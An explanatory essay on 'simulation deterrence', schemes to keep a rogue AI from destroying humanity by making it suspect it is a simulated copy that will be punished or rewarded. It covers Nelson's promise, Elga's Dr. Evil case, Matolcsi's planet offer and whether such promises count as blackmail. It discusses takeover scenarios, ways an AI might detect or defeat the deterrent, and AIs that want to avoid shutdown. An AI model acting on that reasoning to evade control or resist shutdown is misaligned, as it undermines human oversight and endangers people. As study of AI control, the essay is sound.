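# Threatening AIs with Simulated Punishment: Blackmail, Refusal and the Risk of Suffering

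## The proposal to deter a rogue AI with simulations

Simulation deterrence is a proposal for influencing an AI that humanity has failed to control. People promise that, if humanity survives the arrival of very powerful AI, they will use some of their computing power to simulate the hostile AI that might have arisen instead. They will punish the simulated copies that attack humans and reward those that leave humans alone. A real rogue AI that knows of the promise cannot be sure whether it is the original or a copy, so it may behave well out of self-interest.

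The idea dates from 2007, and its inventor thought of it as a possible last line of defence. It raises questions in decision theory (should the AI care about the promise?), game theory (should anyone make it?) and ethics (what do people owe the copies?). Critics object that the scheme is blackmail, that a rational agent would ignore it, and that making and carrying out such threats could cause enormous suffering.

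### Nelson's promise

Rolf Nelson proposed the scheme on SL4, a mailing list about the far future of technology. In *Message to Any Future AI*, Turchin (2021) calls it the most explicit proposal of its kind. Turchin's text is itself addressed to a future AI, in the hope of changing its behaviour.

Nelson began with two possible futures. In one, engineers build a strong friendly AI in 2040 and all is well. In the other, someone accidentally releases a rogue AI in 2040 whose only goal is to work out a calculation, C, to 400 decimal places. This AI has absorbed the internet and invented self-replicating nanobots, and it is about to turn the whole Earth into computing hardware. People would die only as a side effect. Nelson then stipulated that nothing anyone does before 2040 can change the odds of either future, and asked what a person living in 2007 could still do about the bad one.

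Nelson proposed making a public and credible promise. If a friendly AI is built instead of the rogue one, then once things have settled down, say in 2050, he will ask it to create a copy of the rogue AI that never existed. The copy will have the beliefs, goals, inputs and observations that the original would have had, so it cannot reliably tell that it is a copy. Nelson will let it run until it thinks it is about to decide humanity's fate. If it goes ahead, he will shut it down before it finishes calculation C. If it rewrites its own code to become friendly and finds a harmless way to do the calculation, he will let it finish.

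In the future that went wrong, the rogue AI in 2040 has read the promise along with everything else online. It can't tell from what it sees whether it is the real AI, free to use the Earth as it likes, or the copy in 2050, about to lose its calculation. Nelson claimed only that the AI *may* hold back, and suspected that the outcome would depend on the philosophical views about probability that it implicitly holds.

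The argument depends heavily on the choice of goal. A calculation is just as complete when a simulated AI performs it as when a real one does, because a physical computer runs through the steps either way. It is also finite, so humans can grant it using few resources. An AI that wants as many real paperclips as possible would be harder to deter. It might reason that simulated paperclips are worthless, so nothing it does in a simulation matters and it should act as if it were real. To influence such an AI, the simulators would have to reward it outside the simulation.

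Nelson also offered a second-order promise, because the two AIs are smarter than any human and should do the hard thinking. In 2050 Nelson will ask the friendly AI which promise a person could have made in 2007 that would have worked best on a rogue AI, and will then act as though that had been the promise. A rogue AI in 2040 can work out the same answer, so nobody in 2007 has to know the wording.

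In November 2007 Nelson tightened this into an "Open Promise", on the blog that also carries Nelson's *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012). A promise qualifies only if keeping it requires no preparation before powerful AI arrives, it uses no more than about a hundred-thousandth of humanity's later resources, and publicly committing to it raises humanity's expected prospects by at least the same fraction. Lowering the chance of destruction from 50% to just under 49.9995% would meet the last condition. If the later AI finds no qualifying promise, nobody owes anything.

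The punishment in these early versions is mild. Nelson proposed switching the copy off rather than hurting it, and the Open Promise exempts everyone from acts they find blatantly unethical. If a future society forbids inflicting pain on simulated beings, the promise would not require anyone to do so. Whether a combination of penalty and reward counts as a threat is a separate question, which depends on what one thinks the copy is entitled to.

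### Dr. Evil and self-locating uncertainty

A person can know every relevant fact about the world and still not know which of several indistinguishable people in it they are. Philosophers call this self-locating uncertainty, and Nelson's scheme tries to induce it in a machine. The philosopher Adam Elga had already described a very similar case with a human villain. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), Dr. Evil is in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, about to destroy the Earth, when he receives a letter from the Philosophy Defense Force. In it, the Force explains that it has made a perfect duplicate of him, called Dup, who is now reading the same letter in a replica of the battlestation. If Dup surrenders within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well, and if he does not, it will torture him. Dr. Evil knows that the Force never sends false or misleading messages.

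Elga argues that Dr. Evil should be 50% confident that he is Dup, and should therefore surrender, even if he does not care what happens to duplicates. Dr. Evil knows that Dup is in exactly the same state of mind and is equally sure of being Dr. Evil. On Elga's view, Dr. Evil therefore cannot use his memories of growing up as a young evil mastermind to work out which of the two he is.

Elga argues for the 50% figure with a coin toss. Al goes to sleep, and researchers toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads, then duplicate him whatever the result. On waking, Al should still be 10% confident of heads. If he then learned that he is Al and not the duplicate, he should stay at 10%, since the duplication did not depend on the coin. Elga's third claim, which is contested, is that Al should also stay at 10% if he learned that *either* the coin landed heads and he is Al, *or* it landed tails and he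 is the duplicate. Elga defends it with a variant in which the researchers wake only Al after heads and only the duplicate after tails. He says that whoever wakes up has learned nothing about the coin. If all three claims hold, Al must think it equally likely that he is Al and that he is the duplicate.

Weatherson (2005) disputed this argument in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, saying that indifference principles usually confuse risk, where the odds are known, with uncertainty, where they are not. Marcoci (2018) also rejected it in *Monty Hall saves Dr. Evil*, tracing it to the same mistake that leads people to stay with their first door in the Monty Hall puzzle, even though switching doubles their chance of winning the prize.

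Elga was uneasy too, for a different reason. Dr. Evil could have protected himself beforehand by filling his battlestation with hundreds of brains in vats, each in his own state of mind and each due to be tortured if it *did* surrender. When he read the letter, he would then think he was probably one of those brains and keep fighting. The Force could respond with thousands of brains, and Dr. Evil with millions. Elga disliked the idea that the fate of the Earth could depend on such a "brain race". Nelson, in *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), noted the parallel with AI deterrence and guessed that Elga, if he were honest, would have to say he wouldn't really surrender in Dr. Evil's place. Nelson admitted that this guess was unfalsifiable.

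### Three decision theories, and the word "acausal"

Self-locating uncertainty determines what an agent should believe, but the agent also needs a way to decide what to do given those beliefs. Three families of decision theory give different accounts of how it should choose.

An agent that follows causal decision theory picks the act whose effects it expects to be best. It ignores anything that its choice correlates with but does not cause.

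An agent that follows evidential decision theory picks the act it would be happiest to learn it had chosen. Such an agent has a reason to surrender if its surrender would be good evidence that its duplicate also surrenders, even though neither choice causes the other.

An agent that follows logical decision theory (a family that includes the timeless, updateless and functional theories) treats its choice as the output of a procedure. It chooses the output that would be best overall, counting every place where that procedure runs or where somebody predicts it. Given Nelson's promise, it would treat its choice as one made for the real AI and all the copies at once.

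If Dr. Evil is a causal decision theorist who thinks he may be Dup, he can surrender simply to avoid being tortured, and a rogue AI that reasons causally can spare humanity simply to avoid being switched off. Only the connection between the two futures is "acausal", meaning that influence works through one party's reasoning about what another would do, with no message or physical contact between them. The humans who keep the promise in 2050 live in a future where the rogue AI never arose, so neither can ever reach the other. Nelson's text does reach the AI causally, but in principle the threat could work without it, because an AI clever enough to foresee that survivors might run such tests would have the same worry without reading the text.

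### How many copies would be enough

Let *p* be the probability that humanity succeeds and *N* the number of copies it then runs. Failure has probability 1 − *p* and produces one real rogue AI. Success produces *N* copies with the same experiences. If the AI weights each future by the number of AIs in it that share its experiences, its credence in being a copy is

*pN* / (*pN* + 1 − *p*).

Suppose *p* is 0.1. With one copy the credence is 10%, with nine copies it is 50%, and with 891 copies it is 89.1 / (89.1 + 0.9), or 99%. In general, a credence of 99% requires 99(1 − *p*)/*p* copies, a number that rises quickly as *p* falls. If the chance of success is one in a thousand, it is 98,901.

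Humanity would not need to guess exactly which rogue AI it had escaped. It could draw its *N* copies from the range of rogue AIs that might have been built, in proportion to how likely each design was. Any one design would then be rarer among both the copies and the real AIs by the same factor, so the ratio of copies to real AIs would stay the same. Matching those proportions could be difficult, however.

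The larger difficulty is that counting copies across possible futures means treating a future as more probable because it contains more beings like oneself. This is the self-indication assumption, and it has strange consequences, such as making a theory nearly certain just because it implies more observers. Elga's principle does not support the assumption, because it covers only duplicates in the same possible world, such as Dr. Evil and Dup. Elga calls it absurd to extend equal credence to indistinguishable predicaments in different possible worlds, since every ordinary person would then have to give equal weight to being a brain in a vat. Nelson's original and copies live in different futures, only one of which comes about. The principle might apply if both futures are real, as on the many-worlds reading of quantum mechanics, where some branches of history succeed and others fail. Even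 then, one would have to decide how much weight to give each branch.

Under a rival rule, the self-sampling assumption, the agent reasons as if it were a random member of some reference class of observers within whichever world is actual. Suppose the class contains only these AIs. Its members are all copies if humanity succeeded, and its only member is the real AI if humanity failed. Every member has exactly the same experience in both cases, so the experience is not evidence for either future, and the AI's credence that it is a copy stays at *p*. If *p* is 0.1, that credence is 10% whether there is one copy, 891 or a billion.

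How much this matters depends on how far sparing humanity lowers the AI's chance of achieving its goal. Suppose an AI like Nelson's would finish C with probability *A* if it took the Earth and *B* if it spared humanity, and that a copy that attacks never finishes. Let *s* be the AI's credence that it is a copy. Attacking is then worth (1 − *s*)*A* and sparing humanity is worth *B*. If *A* is 1 and *B* is 0.95, any *s* above 5% is enough to deter the AI, and even the self-sampling rule, which ignores the number of copies, gives 10%. If *B* is only 0.5, *s* has to exceed 50%, which the copy-counting rule can reach only with ten or more copies and the self-sampling rule can't reach with any number.

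The same calculation works for an AI with open-ended ambitions if the reward lies outside the simulation. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) proposes giving each well-behaved copy ten planets in the real universe in return for leaving one planet to the humans. A copy that misbehaves can expect at best a server to run on. If *s* is the probability that the AI is in a simulation, an AI that values planets equally should accept whenever 10*s* exceeds 1 − *s*, which means *s* is above 1/11, or about 9%.

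A logically updateless agent can avoid the dispute over credences because it compares whole policies by the probabilities it started with. Its choice then depends on whether the reward accumulates across copies. If it sees no added value in finishing C more than once, a policy of sparing humans achieves *B* in both futures and a policy of attacking achieves (1 − *p*)*A*, so the number of copies doesn't matter, just as under self-sampling. If what the copies receive adds up, as planets do, the policy of sparing gains 10*pN* planets in expectation and loses 1 − *p*, so the number of copies matters as it does under the copy-counting rule. The agent might also ask whether anyone would have made the promise if its policy had been to ignore it, and the most serious objection to the scheme starts from that question.

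### Ways the promise could fail

Nelson did not expect the scheme to work reliably, and in December 2007 listed six things that would make an AI "deterrence-proof". The AI might destroy the world before it considered simulations. Its reasoning might depart from ideal probability theory in a way that made it reject the hypothesis. Its makers, sure that their own world is real, might build that belief in as an axiom, or an evolutionary process might produce the same axiom because acting on it is useful. An AI that reasoned evidentially might create many simulated copies of itself, which is Dr. Evil's defence with the brains in vats. Its goals might refer explicitly to things outside any simulation, or include a standing aim never to be manipulated by reward or punishment.

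Nelson thought the cases of haste, faulty reasoning and built-in axioms were irrational in the sense that AIs in this position, real and simulated together, would on average achieve more of their goals if they took the possibility of simulation seriously. That is true if one counts the copies' results alongside the original's, but an AI that cares only about what happens in the real 2040 has no reason to include the copies.

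The 2012 list, *Things that could go wrong (version 2)*, shifts much of the focus to problems on the human side. A friendly outcome may have no significant chance of happening, or nobody may bother to run the simulations if it does. Useful simulations may require too many resources, or a simulated AI may escape and cause the catastrophe that humanity had just avoided. Later ethical rules about creating minds may also forbid the exercise. Nelson also worried about a "credibility gap", in which people endorse the promise now but, once safe, lose the desire to keep it or keep it in some trivial, convenient way that deters nothing. This problem is fundamental because by the time anyone can keep the promise, doing so can no longer cause any good in their own future. Any benefit would fall in a future that did not happen. Turchin sees a similar weakness. The rogue AI may doubt that Nelson will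 have any access to a friendly AI in 2050, that such an AI could model it accurately, or that anyone will ever build one.

The proposal may also fail because of the AI's design, reasoning or goals. Some designs may be unable to represent a computer more powerful than themselves, and so be unable to imagine their simulators. Other simulation arguments, involving other simulators, may far outweigh this one in the AI's calculations. If the AI wants as large a share of the cosmos as possible, and even a small change of plan carries some minimum loss or risk, humans may be unwilling to offer enough to make up for it. The AI may regard the arrangement as coercion and either ignore it by policy or retaliate. Nelson also remarks that humans have heard simulation arguments for years and never change what they do, and that the reasons might apply to other minds.

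Nelson thought the chance of success was small but not negligible, and that this might justify the attempt because humanity's survival was at stake. The Open Promise keeps the burden of trying correspondingly small. This expected-value argument is sound as long as a failed attempt leaves humanity no worse off. That is true of most entries on both lists, in which the promise has no effect. The exceptions are escape and retaliation, which get a few words each. Nelson did not try to estimate how bad things could become if people adopted the practice more widely, or with harsher penalties than shutdown.

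### Later versions

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* describes a similar idea, "anthropic capture", in which an AI with modest, easily satisfied goals thinks it may well be in a simulation and behaves as it expects the simulators to reward. In Matolcsi's version, the AI must make a binding commitment early on not to harm humans, before it is clever enough to work out whether its world is a simulation. A copy that starts testing whether it is in a simulation before committing forfeits the reward. This answers an obvious worry about Nelson's scheme, that a superintelligence would recognize the simulation.

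Two recent proposals do not rely on a human promise. In *A testable framework for AI alignment*, Habdank (2026) proposes using prompts or training to instil in an AI a worldview called "Simulation Theology". In this worldview, our universe is a training run. A being outside it, the "Higher-Level Optimizer", uses human lives as data to train minds that will later work in the outside reality, much as engineers train a robot's control software on thousands of simulated robots. The AI is a by-product of the run and will cease to exist when it ends. If the AI harms, coerces or homogenises humanity, it spoils the data, and the Optimizer may intervene or end everything. The worldview gives the AI a purpose to share, a stake in human welfare and an observer from whom it can hide nothing. Habdank wants the purpose to be the AI's main motive, with deterrence as a backstop.

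A harmful plan is irrational for the AI when *cqL* > *G*, where *c* is the AI's credence in the worldview, *q* is the chance that the plan provokes an intervention or the end of the run, *L* is the value the AI places on the run's continuing, and *G* is its expected gain from the plan. With a credence of 1% and a 10% chance of provoking a response, the AI must value continuation at more than 1,000 times the gain to be deterred. Habdank accepts that the strength of the deterrent scales with *c*, and that an AI which does not believe the worldview is not deterred.

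Simulation Theology looks weakest in the reason it gives an AI to believe in the Optimizer's purpose. Nelson's promise, if credible, is some evidence that simulators with known intentions will exist. Habdank, by contrast, chose the Optimizer's purpose because it would serve alignment, says so openly, and insists that trainers present the worldview to the AI as a constructed hypothesis. An AI that learns all this has little reason to give that particular purpose much weight. Habdank supports the approach by citing experiments in which language models took fewer covert actions when they recognised that they were being tested. But those models were responding to the prospect of an ordinary evaluation by their developers, which is far more probable than an optimizer outside the universe. Nobody has yet trained a model on Simulation Theology. Habdank proposes comparing it with several alternatives,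 including a bare threat of shutdown and an equally elaborate cosmology unrelated to alignment, and concedes that developers should prefer a simpler alternative if it worked as well.

The "Simulation Gambit" relies on even less. *Why ASIs Might Self-Align* (Chowdhury, 2025) presented it on 25 December 2025, and a shorter version, *A Neglected Alignment Strategy* (Mental Maths Mentor, 2026), appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2026. The argument assumes that advanced civilisations run far more simulations than there are real worlds, that any civilisation able to deploy a superintelligence would test it in simulation first, that the testers "prune" the runs in which the AI turns on its makers, and that the AI wants to go on existing. On these assumptions, the AI should cooperate whether it is in a simulation or the real world.

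Chowdhury extends this to several AIs that might conspire, using a table of payoffs. Against a cooperating partner, an AI earns 10 by cooperating and 15 by defecting. Against a defector, it gets −5 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Against a "honeypot", a partner whom the simulators control, it gets 10 by cooperating and minus infinity by defecting. Without the honeypot this is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, and defection is better by 5 whatever the partner does. The argument therefore depends on the infinite penalty, which makes any non-zero chance of a honeypot outweigh everything else. With a finite penalty of 90, the AI should cooperate only if it thinks the chance of a honeypot is above about 5%. An infinite penalty could also justify any other behaviour. If the simulators pruned the *cooperative* AIs, perhaps because they were breeding for raw capability, the same reasoning would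 favour defection. Chowdhury raises this possibility in an addendum of January 2026 and calls it the weakest link, since nobody inside a simulation can know for certain what the simulators want.

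## Threats and offers: when a simulation promise counts as blackmail

Many people who think a clever AI would ignore threats also think it would accept a good offer. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, describes such an agent in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*. The agent trades with anyone who leaves it with more of what it wants, and gives nothing to anyone who threatens to hurt it. If a rogue AI reasons like this, simulation deterrence can work only when the promise is an offer.

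Threats and offers are hard to tell apart because they have the same logical form. A robber who demands "your money or your life" is making a threat, but a drug company that charges for a life-saving drug may be making an offer, even though both make a person's survival depend on payment.

### Measuring against a baseline

Philosophers usually distinguish threats from offers using a baseline, the situation the target would have been in without the proposal. A threat would leave the target worse off than the baseline, and an offer would not. The approach comes from Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* explains how to apply it.

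Any such proposal has two branches, one for each thing the target might do. It is a threat if the branch the target likes less is worse than the baseline, and an offer if it isn't. A robber will hurt a passer-by if she keeps her valuables and leave her alone if she hands them over. She likes the first branch less, and people who keep their valuables don't normally get hurt, so this is a threat. A travel agent will provide a holiday if the customer pays and no holiday if he doesn't. The customer likes the second branch less, but having no free holiday is normal, so this is an offer. Some proposals, which philosophers call "throffers", would leave the target better off than the baseline if it complies and worse off if it refuses. By this method they count as threats because only the less welcome branch matters, so adding a reward to a promise of punishment doesn't turn it into an offer.

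The method needs a way of choosing the baseline, because the choice can determine whether a proposal is a threat or an offer. *Coercion*, an encyclopedia entry by Kiener, distinguishes a statistical baseline (what would normally happen) from a moral one (what ought to happen). In an example from Nozick, a slave owner who beats his slave every morning proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does a certain task. The proposal is an offer compared with the slave's normal day, but a threat compared with how people ought to treat him. Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer the moral one, so the proposal is a threat.

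Nozick's rule gives the intuitive answer for a slave, whose preferences agree with justice, but a poor one for a conqueror. An AI that has just seized the Earth would keep it in the normal course of events, though morally it ought to give it back. The AI prefers the baseline on which it keeps the Earth, so the rule counts almost any promise to take something away from it as a threat. Other philosophers always use the moral baseline. Alan Wertheimer, whose book on coercion draws on American law, says that a proposal is a threat if it would leave the recipient worse off than he ought to be, which usually means violating his rights. On that view, a police officer who tells a gunman to drop his weapon or be shot may not be threatening him.

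Harry Frankfurt proposed a baseline that doesn't depend on custom and mostly doesn't depend on morality. *Coercion* (2026), a university course handout, describes his "subtraction baseline" as whatever would have happened if the proposer had never intervened. A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than they were last week, but no worse off than if he had never dealt with them, so he is only making a poorer offer. The slave owner's proposal is a threat because there would be no beatings without him. Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, used a similar comparison to explain what is wrong with protection rackets. Someone who pays a racketeer to leave him alone gets only what he would have had if the racketeer did not exist.

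### Paying to do harm

Decision theorists often add a test of the threatener's motives. When an imaginary opponent suggests punishing simulated copies of an AI, Soares describes this as "ruining its day if it does something you don't like, at cost to yourself", to change its behaviour, and calls it a threat "in the technical sense". The test is whether the harm would be worth doing if it could not influence anybody. If the proposer would go ahead anyway, he is giving a warning, and what he asks for in return for stopping may be reasonable.

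Nozick had described the same distinction with a neighbour who plans to build an ugly structure on his own land. If he really wants it, paying him to abandon the plan is a genuine exchange, even though the buyer would be happier if the neighbour did not exist. If he made the plan only to be paid for dropping it, the buyer gets only relief from a problem that would not exist without the prospect of payment.

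The cost test and a baseline of rights can give different results. In an example from *Semi-open thread blackmail*, a post inviting borderline cases, one party agrees to make a car for another for £100. The contract doesn't specify the colour, because black paint costs £1 and green costs £150, and the buyer, who much prefers black, assumes that nobody would use green. Suppose the maker demands another £20 for a black car. The buyer has no contractual right to black, so on a strict reading of their rights this is not a threat. Under the cost test it is a threat, because green paint would cost the maker £149 more than black and benefit nobody, so the only reason to mention it is to get the £20.

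A threat is a commitment to leave the target worse off than a stated baseline unless the target complies, even though carrying it out would also leave the threatener worse off. The definition needs the baseline to establish what counts as harm. It also needs the threatener's loss, because otherwise any factory that would pollute anyway could be accused of blackmail when it asks for money to stop.

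### Four promises

Simulation promises differ greatly in what would happen to a copy that attacks humans. The harshest promise is to torture it. Nelson would switch it off before it finished its calculation. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, David Matolcsi would give a cooperative copy ten real planets, while a defiant one would get at best a server to run on.

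Matolcsi has separate terms for an AI that only wants to survive, to protect its reward signal or to finish some large but limited task. If a copy builds a successor AI that is aligned with humanity and gives it power, the simulators guarantee the copy's survival or the completion of its task. If it merely leaves humans safe and free, they flip a coin. If it harms them needlessly, its chance is at most 25%. These are the results of applying each test to what happens to a defiant copy:

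| What a defiant copy gets | Compared with what a victorious AI normally keeps | Compared with what it ought to get | Compared with nobody having thought of it | Do the simulators pay to harm it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture | Threat | Threat | Threat | Yes |
| Shutdown | Threat | Offer, unless it has a right to keep running | Offer | No, because shutdown saves computing power |
| A server instead of ten planets | Threat | Offer | Offer | No |
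| At most a 25% chance of survival | Threat | Offer, unless it has a right to keep running | Offer, if a chance of survival is better than never existing | Arguably, if they would otherwise have given it a server |

The statistical baseline is the least useful of these. Nobody has ever run such simulations, so there is no normal treatment of a copy to compare a promise with. The closest substitute is what an AI expects when it has just taken over a world, which is to keep it. Even Matolcsi's server is far worse than that. Using this expectation as the baseline treats the universe as the AI's property by default and makes every simulation promise a threat, however generous.

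Nelson's shutdown does better on the other tests. If nobody had thought of the AI, there would be no copy, and nobody would perform calculation C in the future where humanity succeeded. Compared with that, shutting the copy down before it finishes C is no worse for the AI's goal, and letting it finish is better. The people running the scheme spend resources to create the copy, but creating it doesn't harm that goal.

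Whether the promise counts as blackmail also depends on when one measures the AI's prospects. In the earlier case, the AI is certain to finish C if it takes the Earth and has a 95% chance if it spares humanity, and humanity's chance of success is 10%. Without the promise, an AI about to take over expects to finish C for certain. With the promise, if it thinks there is a 10% chance that it is a copy, its chance of finishing C falls to 90% if it attacks and 95% if it holds back, so it is worse off either way, much like the robber's victim.

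But the promise is a pure offer if one measures from before it is settled which future comes about. Without the promise, the AI finishes C only if humanity fails, which has a probability of 90%. With the promise, the AI's chance of finishing C is still 90% if its policy is to attack, and rises to 95% if its policy is to spare humanity. The AI is therefore no worse off if it ignores the promise.

Nelson's scheme benefits from this. An agent that reasons causally from its present situation may see the scheme as a threat, but it has no general policy of refusing threats and will do whatever it expects to turn out best. An agent that chooses policies in advance is more likely to have such a policy, but to that agent shutdown looks like an offer. However, the argument requires the AI to care about C in both futures, not only in the real 2040.

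### Is Matolcsi's reward scheme a threat?

Matolcsi wants the scheme to avoid threats and gives two reasons for thinking it does. AIs with most kinds of goals would probably be glad that the extra copies existed, and even a copy that refuses to cooperate can have a safe retirement on a server. In a footnote, Matolcsi says that an AI should benefit from being created whatever it does, partly for moral reasons and partly so that the bargain doesn't count as a threat.

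For an AI that wants planets or paperclips, there is a strong case that the promise is an offer. A server takes away nothing that such an AI would have had without the scheme, and humans have no duty to give planets to an AI that has just tried to conquer humanity. A commenter objected that "fooling" young superintelligences would provoke retaliation from adult ones. Matolcsi replied that the large number of simulations is meant to make the deal attractive to AIs that do not think in terms of acausal trade, not to trick an AI into acting against its interests. For an AI that simply adds up planets, giving ten to each of a million copies is worth the same as giving ten million to one.

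The question becomes more complicated once simulators customarily provide servers out of generosity. Matolcsi mentions that an AI might create a permanently miserable being to test whether it was in a simulation, on the theory that decent simulators would never allow this. The simulators would stop the AI and might withhold its server. It would then be worse off than defiant copies normally are, but no worse off than if nobody had created it. By Frankfurt's standard, it is in the same position as the merchant's customers, who lost a bargain they had no claim to.

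The terms for an AI that wants only to survive are harder to defend. Suppose a real AI of this kind would survive whatever it did, and that it thinks there is a 50% chance it is a copy. Its overall chance of survival is then at most 62.5% if it attacks, 75% if it spares humanity, and 100% if it hands over power. Without the promise, it would have expected to survive for certain, so by its own estimate complying can at best restore that certainty.

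Matolcsi's footnote about the AI always profiting from its creation is attached to the 25% figure, so he would presumably answer that a 25% chance of avoiding shutdown is better than never running. That is true if the AI considers never existing as bad as shutdown. But if it fears shutdown only once it exists, the scheme creates a being and then gives it a 75% chance of shutdown, the outcome it fears most.

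The difference between Matolcsi's two sets of terms is also suspicious. An AI that wants planets can misbehave and still retire on a server, while an AI that wants to survive would probably be shut down for the same misbehaviour. A shortage of resources can't explain this, because the simulators are rich enough to give away planets. The obvious explanation is that the prospect of shutdown would deter the second AI but not the first. If the simulators would have kept the second AI running had it been indifferent to survival, they are choosing shutdown purely for its effect on behaviour. This is very close to a threat, even though switching off a computer takes almost none of their resources. They could avoid the problem by guaranteeing every copy a minimum running time and offering more for cooperation, but this would weaken the incentive.

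### Where the ten planets come from

An offer also has to give the AI more than it gives up, and Soares argues that one popular version does not. In this version, the AI gives humans half of the reachable universe, and they use it to run many copies of the AI and reward the ones that were generous. Soares points out that if the reward is 1% of the universe, an AI that wants paperclips would score 1 by keeping everything and 0.51 by handing over half and getting back 1%, so it keeps everything.

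No choice of numbers can fix this. If the AI hands over a share *h* and humans return a share *r* of the whole, the AI ends up with 1 − *h* + *r*. Humans can't return more than they received, so the AI never ends up with more than 1. Running more copies doesn't help either, because this AI cares about the number of paperclips, not how many of its copies are pleased.

Matolcsi agrees, and proposes that the reward come instead from people in worlds where humanity solved the alignment problem in the ordinary way and now controls its own universe. These people also ask for much less, since the AI risks only one planet, the Earth, for a chance of ten. By the earlier calculation, an AI that values planets equally should accept if its credence in being a copy is above about 9%.

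For an AI that chooses policies in advance, the offer across all the copies must total more than (1 − *p*)/*p* planets, where *p* is humanity's chance of success. That is 9 planets if *p* is 10%, 99 if it is 1%, and about a billion if it is one in a billion. Matolcsi says the figure of ten is made up, and expects the successful humans to decide how many planets to give and how many simulations to run once they can estimate how likely their success was.

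Soares thinks the survivors might still have too little to offer. In comments that Matolcsi quotes, Soares supposes that humanity is 75 quantum coin tosses away from success. Humanity would then succeed in about one in 4 × 10²² branches of history, and the survivors would struggle to buy a single star for the losers with everything they owned. Matolcsi doesn't believe the odds are that bad, and argues that the calculation shouldn't start from humanity's present position anyway. A civilisation that diverged from ours 200 years ago could have handled AI much better and still be similar enough to make the same promise.

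The AI may also lose more than one planet by sparing humans. If doing so delays its spread into space, more galaxies will move out of reach as the universe expands. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that a year's delay loses about one part in five billion of the reachable universe. Allowing for aliens who might claim territory first, Matolcsi puts the loss at no more than one part in a hundred million. This is far more than ten planets, but Matolcsi thinks enough people would contribute to cover it. An AI that spends years checking its plans before launching anything might lose little by leaving the Earth alone in the meantime.

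The humans also give something up, which makes this look more like trade than extortion. Matolcsi admits that it is a bad deal for a total utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible across all worlds and would be exchanging several planets for one. The deal appeals to people who care especially about their friends and children surviving, enough to give up a few distant planets. Both parties can gain because they value the Earth differently.

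### Copies that would not otherwise exist

The subtraction baseline compares how a copy is treated with what would have happened if nobody had thought of the AI. In that case the copy would not exist, so the comparison is between its life and no life.

This matters less for an AI whose goals are entirely outside itself. A paperclip maximiser can count the paperclips in each world without judging whether its copy was better off existing. Threatening to torture the copy would not influence the maximiser, since torture destroys no paperclips. The equivalent threat would be to destroy paperclips that would otherwise have existed. Matolcsi opposes this too, arguing that it is wrong to deliberately make the world worse by another agent's standards, even if that agent feels nothing.

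For an AI that cares about its own life, the baseline sets a very low standard. Simulators could give a copy one pleasant hour and then switch it off for disobedience, and it would be no worse off than if they had never created it. Philosophers call the same puzzle about future people the non-identity problem. It is hard to explain how someone whose life is worth living can have a complaint about the act that created them.

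Another test, from David Zimmerman's work on coercive offers, compares an offer with what the recipient would have if the person making it stopped interfering. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an employer offers starvation wages to a destitute person on an island while preventing her from building a boat. On Zimmerman's view, the offer is coercive because she might have a better life on the mainland without the interference. Simulators also confine the copy they bargain with. Without the confinement, the copy might have escaped and done so well that even ten planets could look poor by comparison. If the simulators had not created the copy either, it could not have done better, because it would not exist. The theory has no obvious rule for deciding which of the simulators' actions to leave out of the comparison.

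Frankfurt's account gives a clearer answer. Withholding a benefit can amount to a threat when the proposer has the target in his power, and the *Coercion* handout lists three conditions for this: the target can't easily get the benefit elsewhere, needs it to avoid serious harm, and is asked for something unfair or improper in return. A drug supplier who will sell to a dependent addict only if he beats someone up meets all three. A copy depends on its simulators even more than the addict depends on his supplier. But the simulators ask the AI not to kill people, which it ought not to do anyway, so Matolcsi's main scheme is an offer despite the extreme imbalance of power. The full guarantee of survival is less clearly an offer, because it requires the AI to give up nearly everything it controls.

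None of this helps when existence itself is bad for the copy. Matolcsi considers an AI that is constantly miserable and wishes it had never existed, but still doesn't want to be switched off, because it is desperate to fill the universe with paperclips. A copy of it would be worse off than if nobody had thought of it, and Matolcsi suspects that such an AI might treat the creation of miserable copies as a threat and refuse to give in. Matolcsi would not create such copies in any case. A real AI of this kind could work that out, conclude that it was not in a simulation, and feel free to kill everyone. Matolcsi accepts this gap in the scheme rather than create lives that will never be glad of their creation.

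### An acquired taste for cruelty

The cost test has a loophole. Someone who enjoys torturing others loses nothing by doing it, so their offer to stop for a fee seems like any other sale. An agent that can change its own preferences could therefore make itself enjoy torture and then ask for money to stop.

Suppose a victim would pay up to 100 units of some resource to avoid torture, and a torturer values carrying it out as much as having 5 units. Both are better off if the victim pays anything between 5 and 100 than if the torture goes ahead. Another agent, with no interest in cruelty, notices that the victim makes such deals. It spends 10 units changing its preferences so that it enjoys torture too, and can then collect almost 100. By the cost test it is now making an offer, so a victim who pays real sadists gives other agents a reason to become sadists.

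Nozick considered a racketeer who "is sadistic and enjoys his work", and thought that the enjoyment made no difference. Morality already forbids the harm, so the racketeer cannot legitimately charge for refraining from it. This is a good reason for a court to punish him, but it is less useful between a rogue AI and a stranger in another world, who may share no morality and have no court.

Nozick's rule about fair prices offers some protection. An author who discovers an embarrassing secret while researching a book may charge for leaving it out, but only as much as the omission would cost in royalties. Under a similar limit, the torturer could charge only 5, so spending 10 to acquire a taste for cruelty would be a waste. But an agent that designs its own preferences can choose how strong they are. If it makes cruelty worth 90 to itself, it may charge 90, and acquiring the taste becomes profitable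 again.

The subtraction baseline flags the trick, since the victim would be better off if the torturer had nothing to do with them, but it also flags people with innocent habits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* describes a case in which Jones strongly disapproves of Smith's watching television, and Smith proposes to change the habit for a fee. This is coercion on the philosopher Michael Gorr's account, which uses the recipient's own preferences as the baseline, even though Smith may simply like television. If Jones refuses to deal with anyone whose absence he would prefer, he gives up some cheap and honest bargains.

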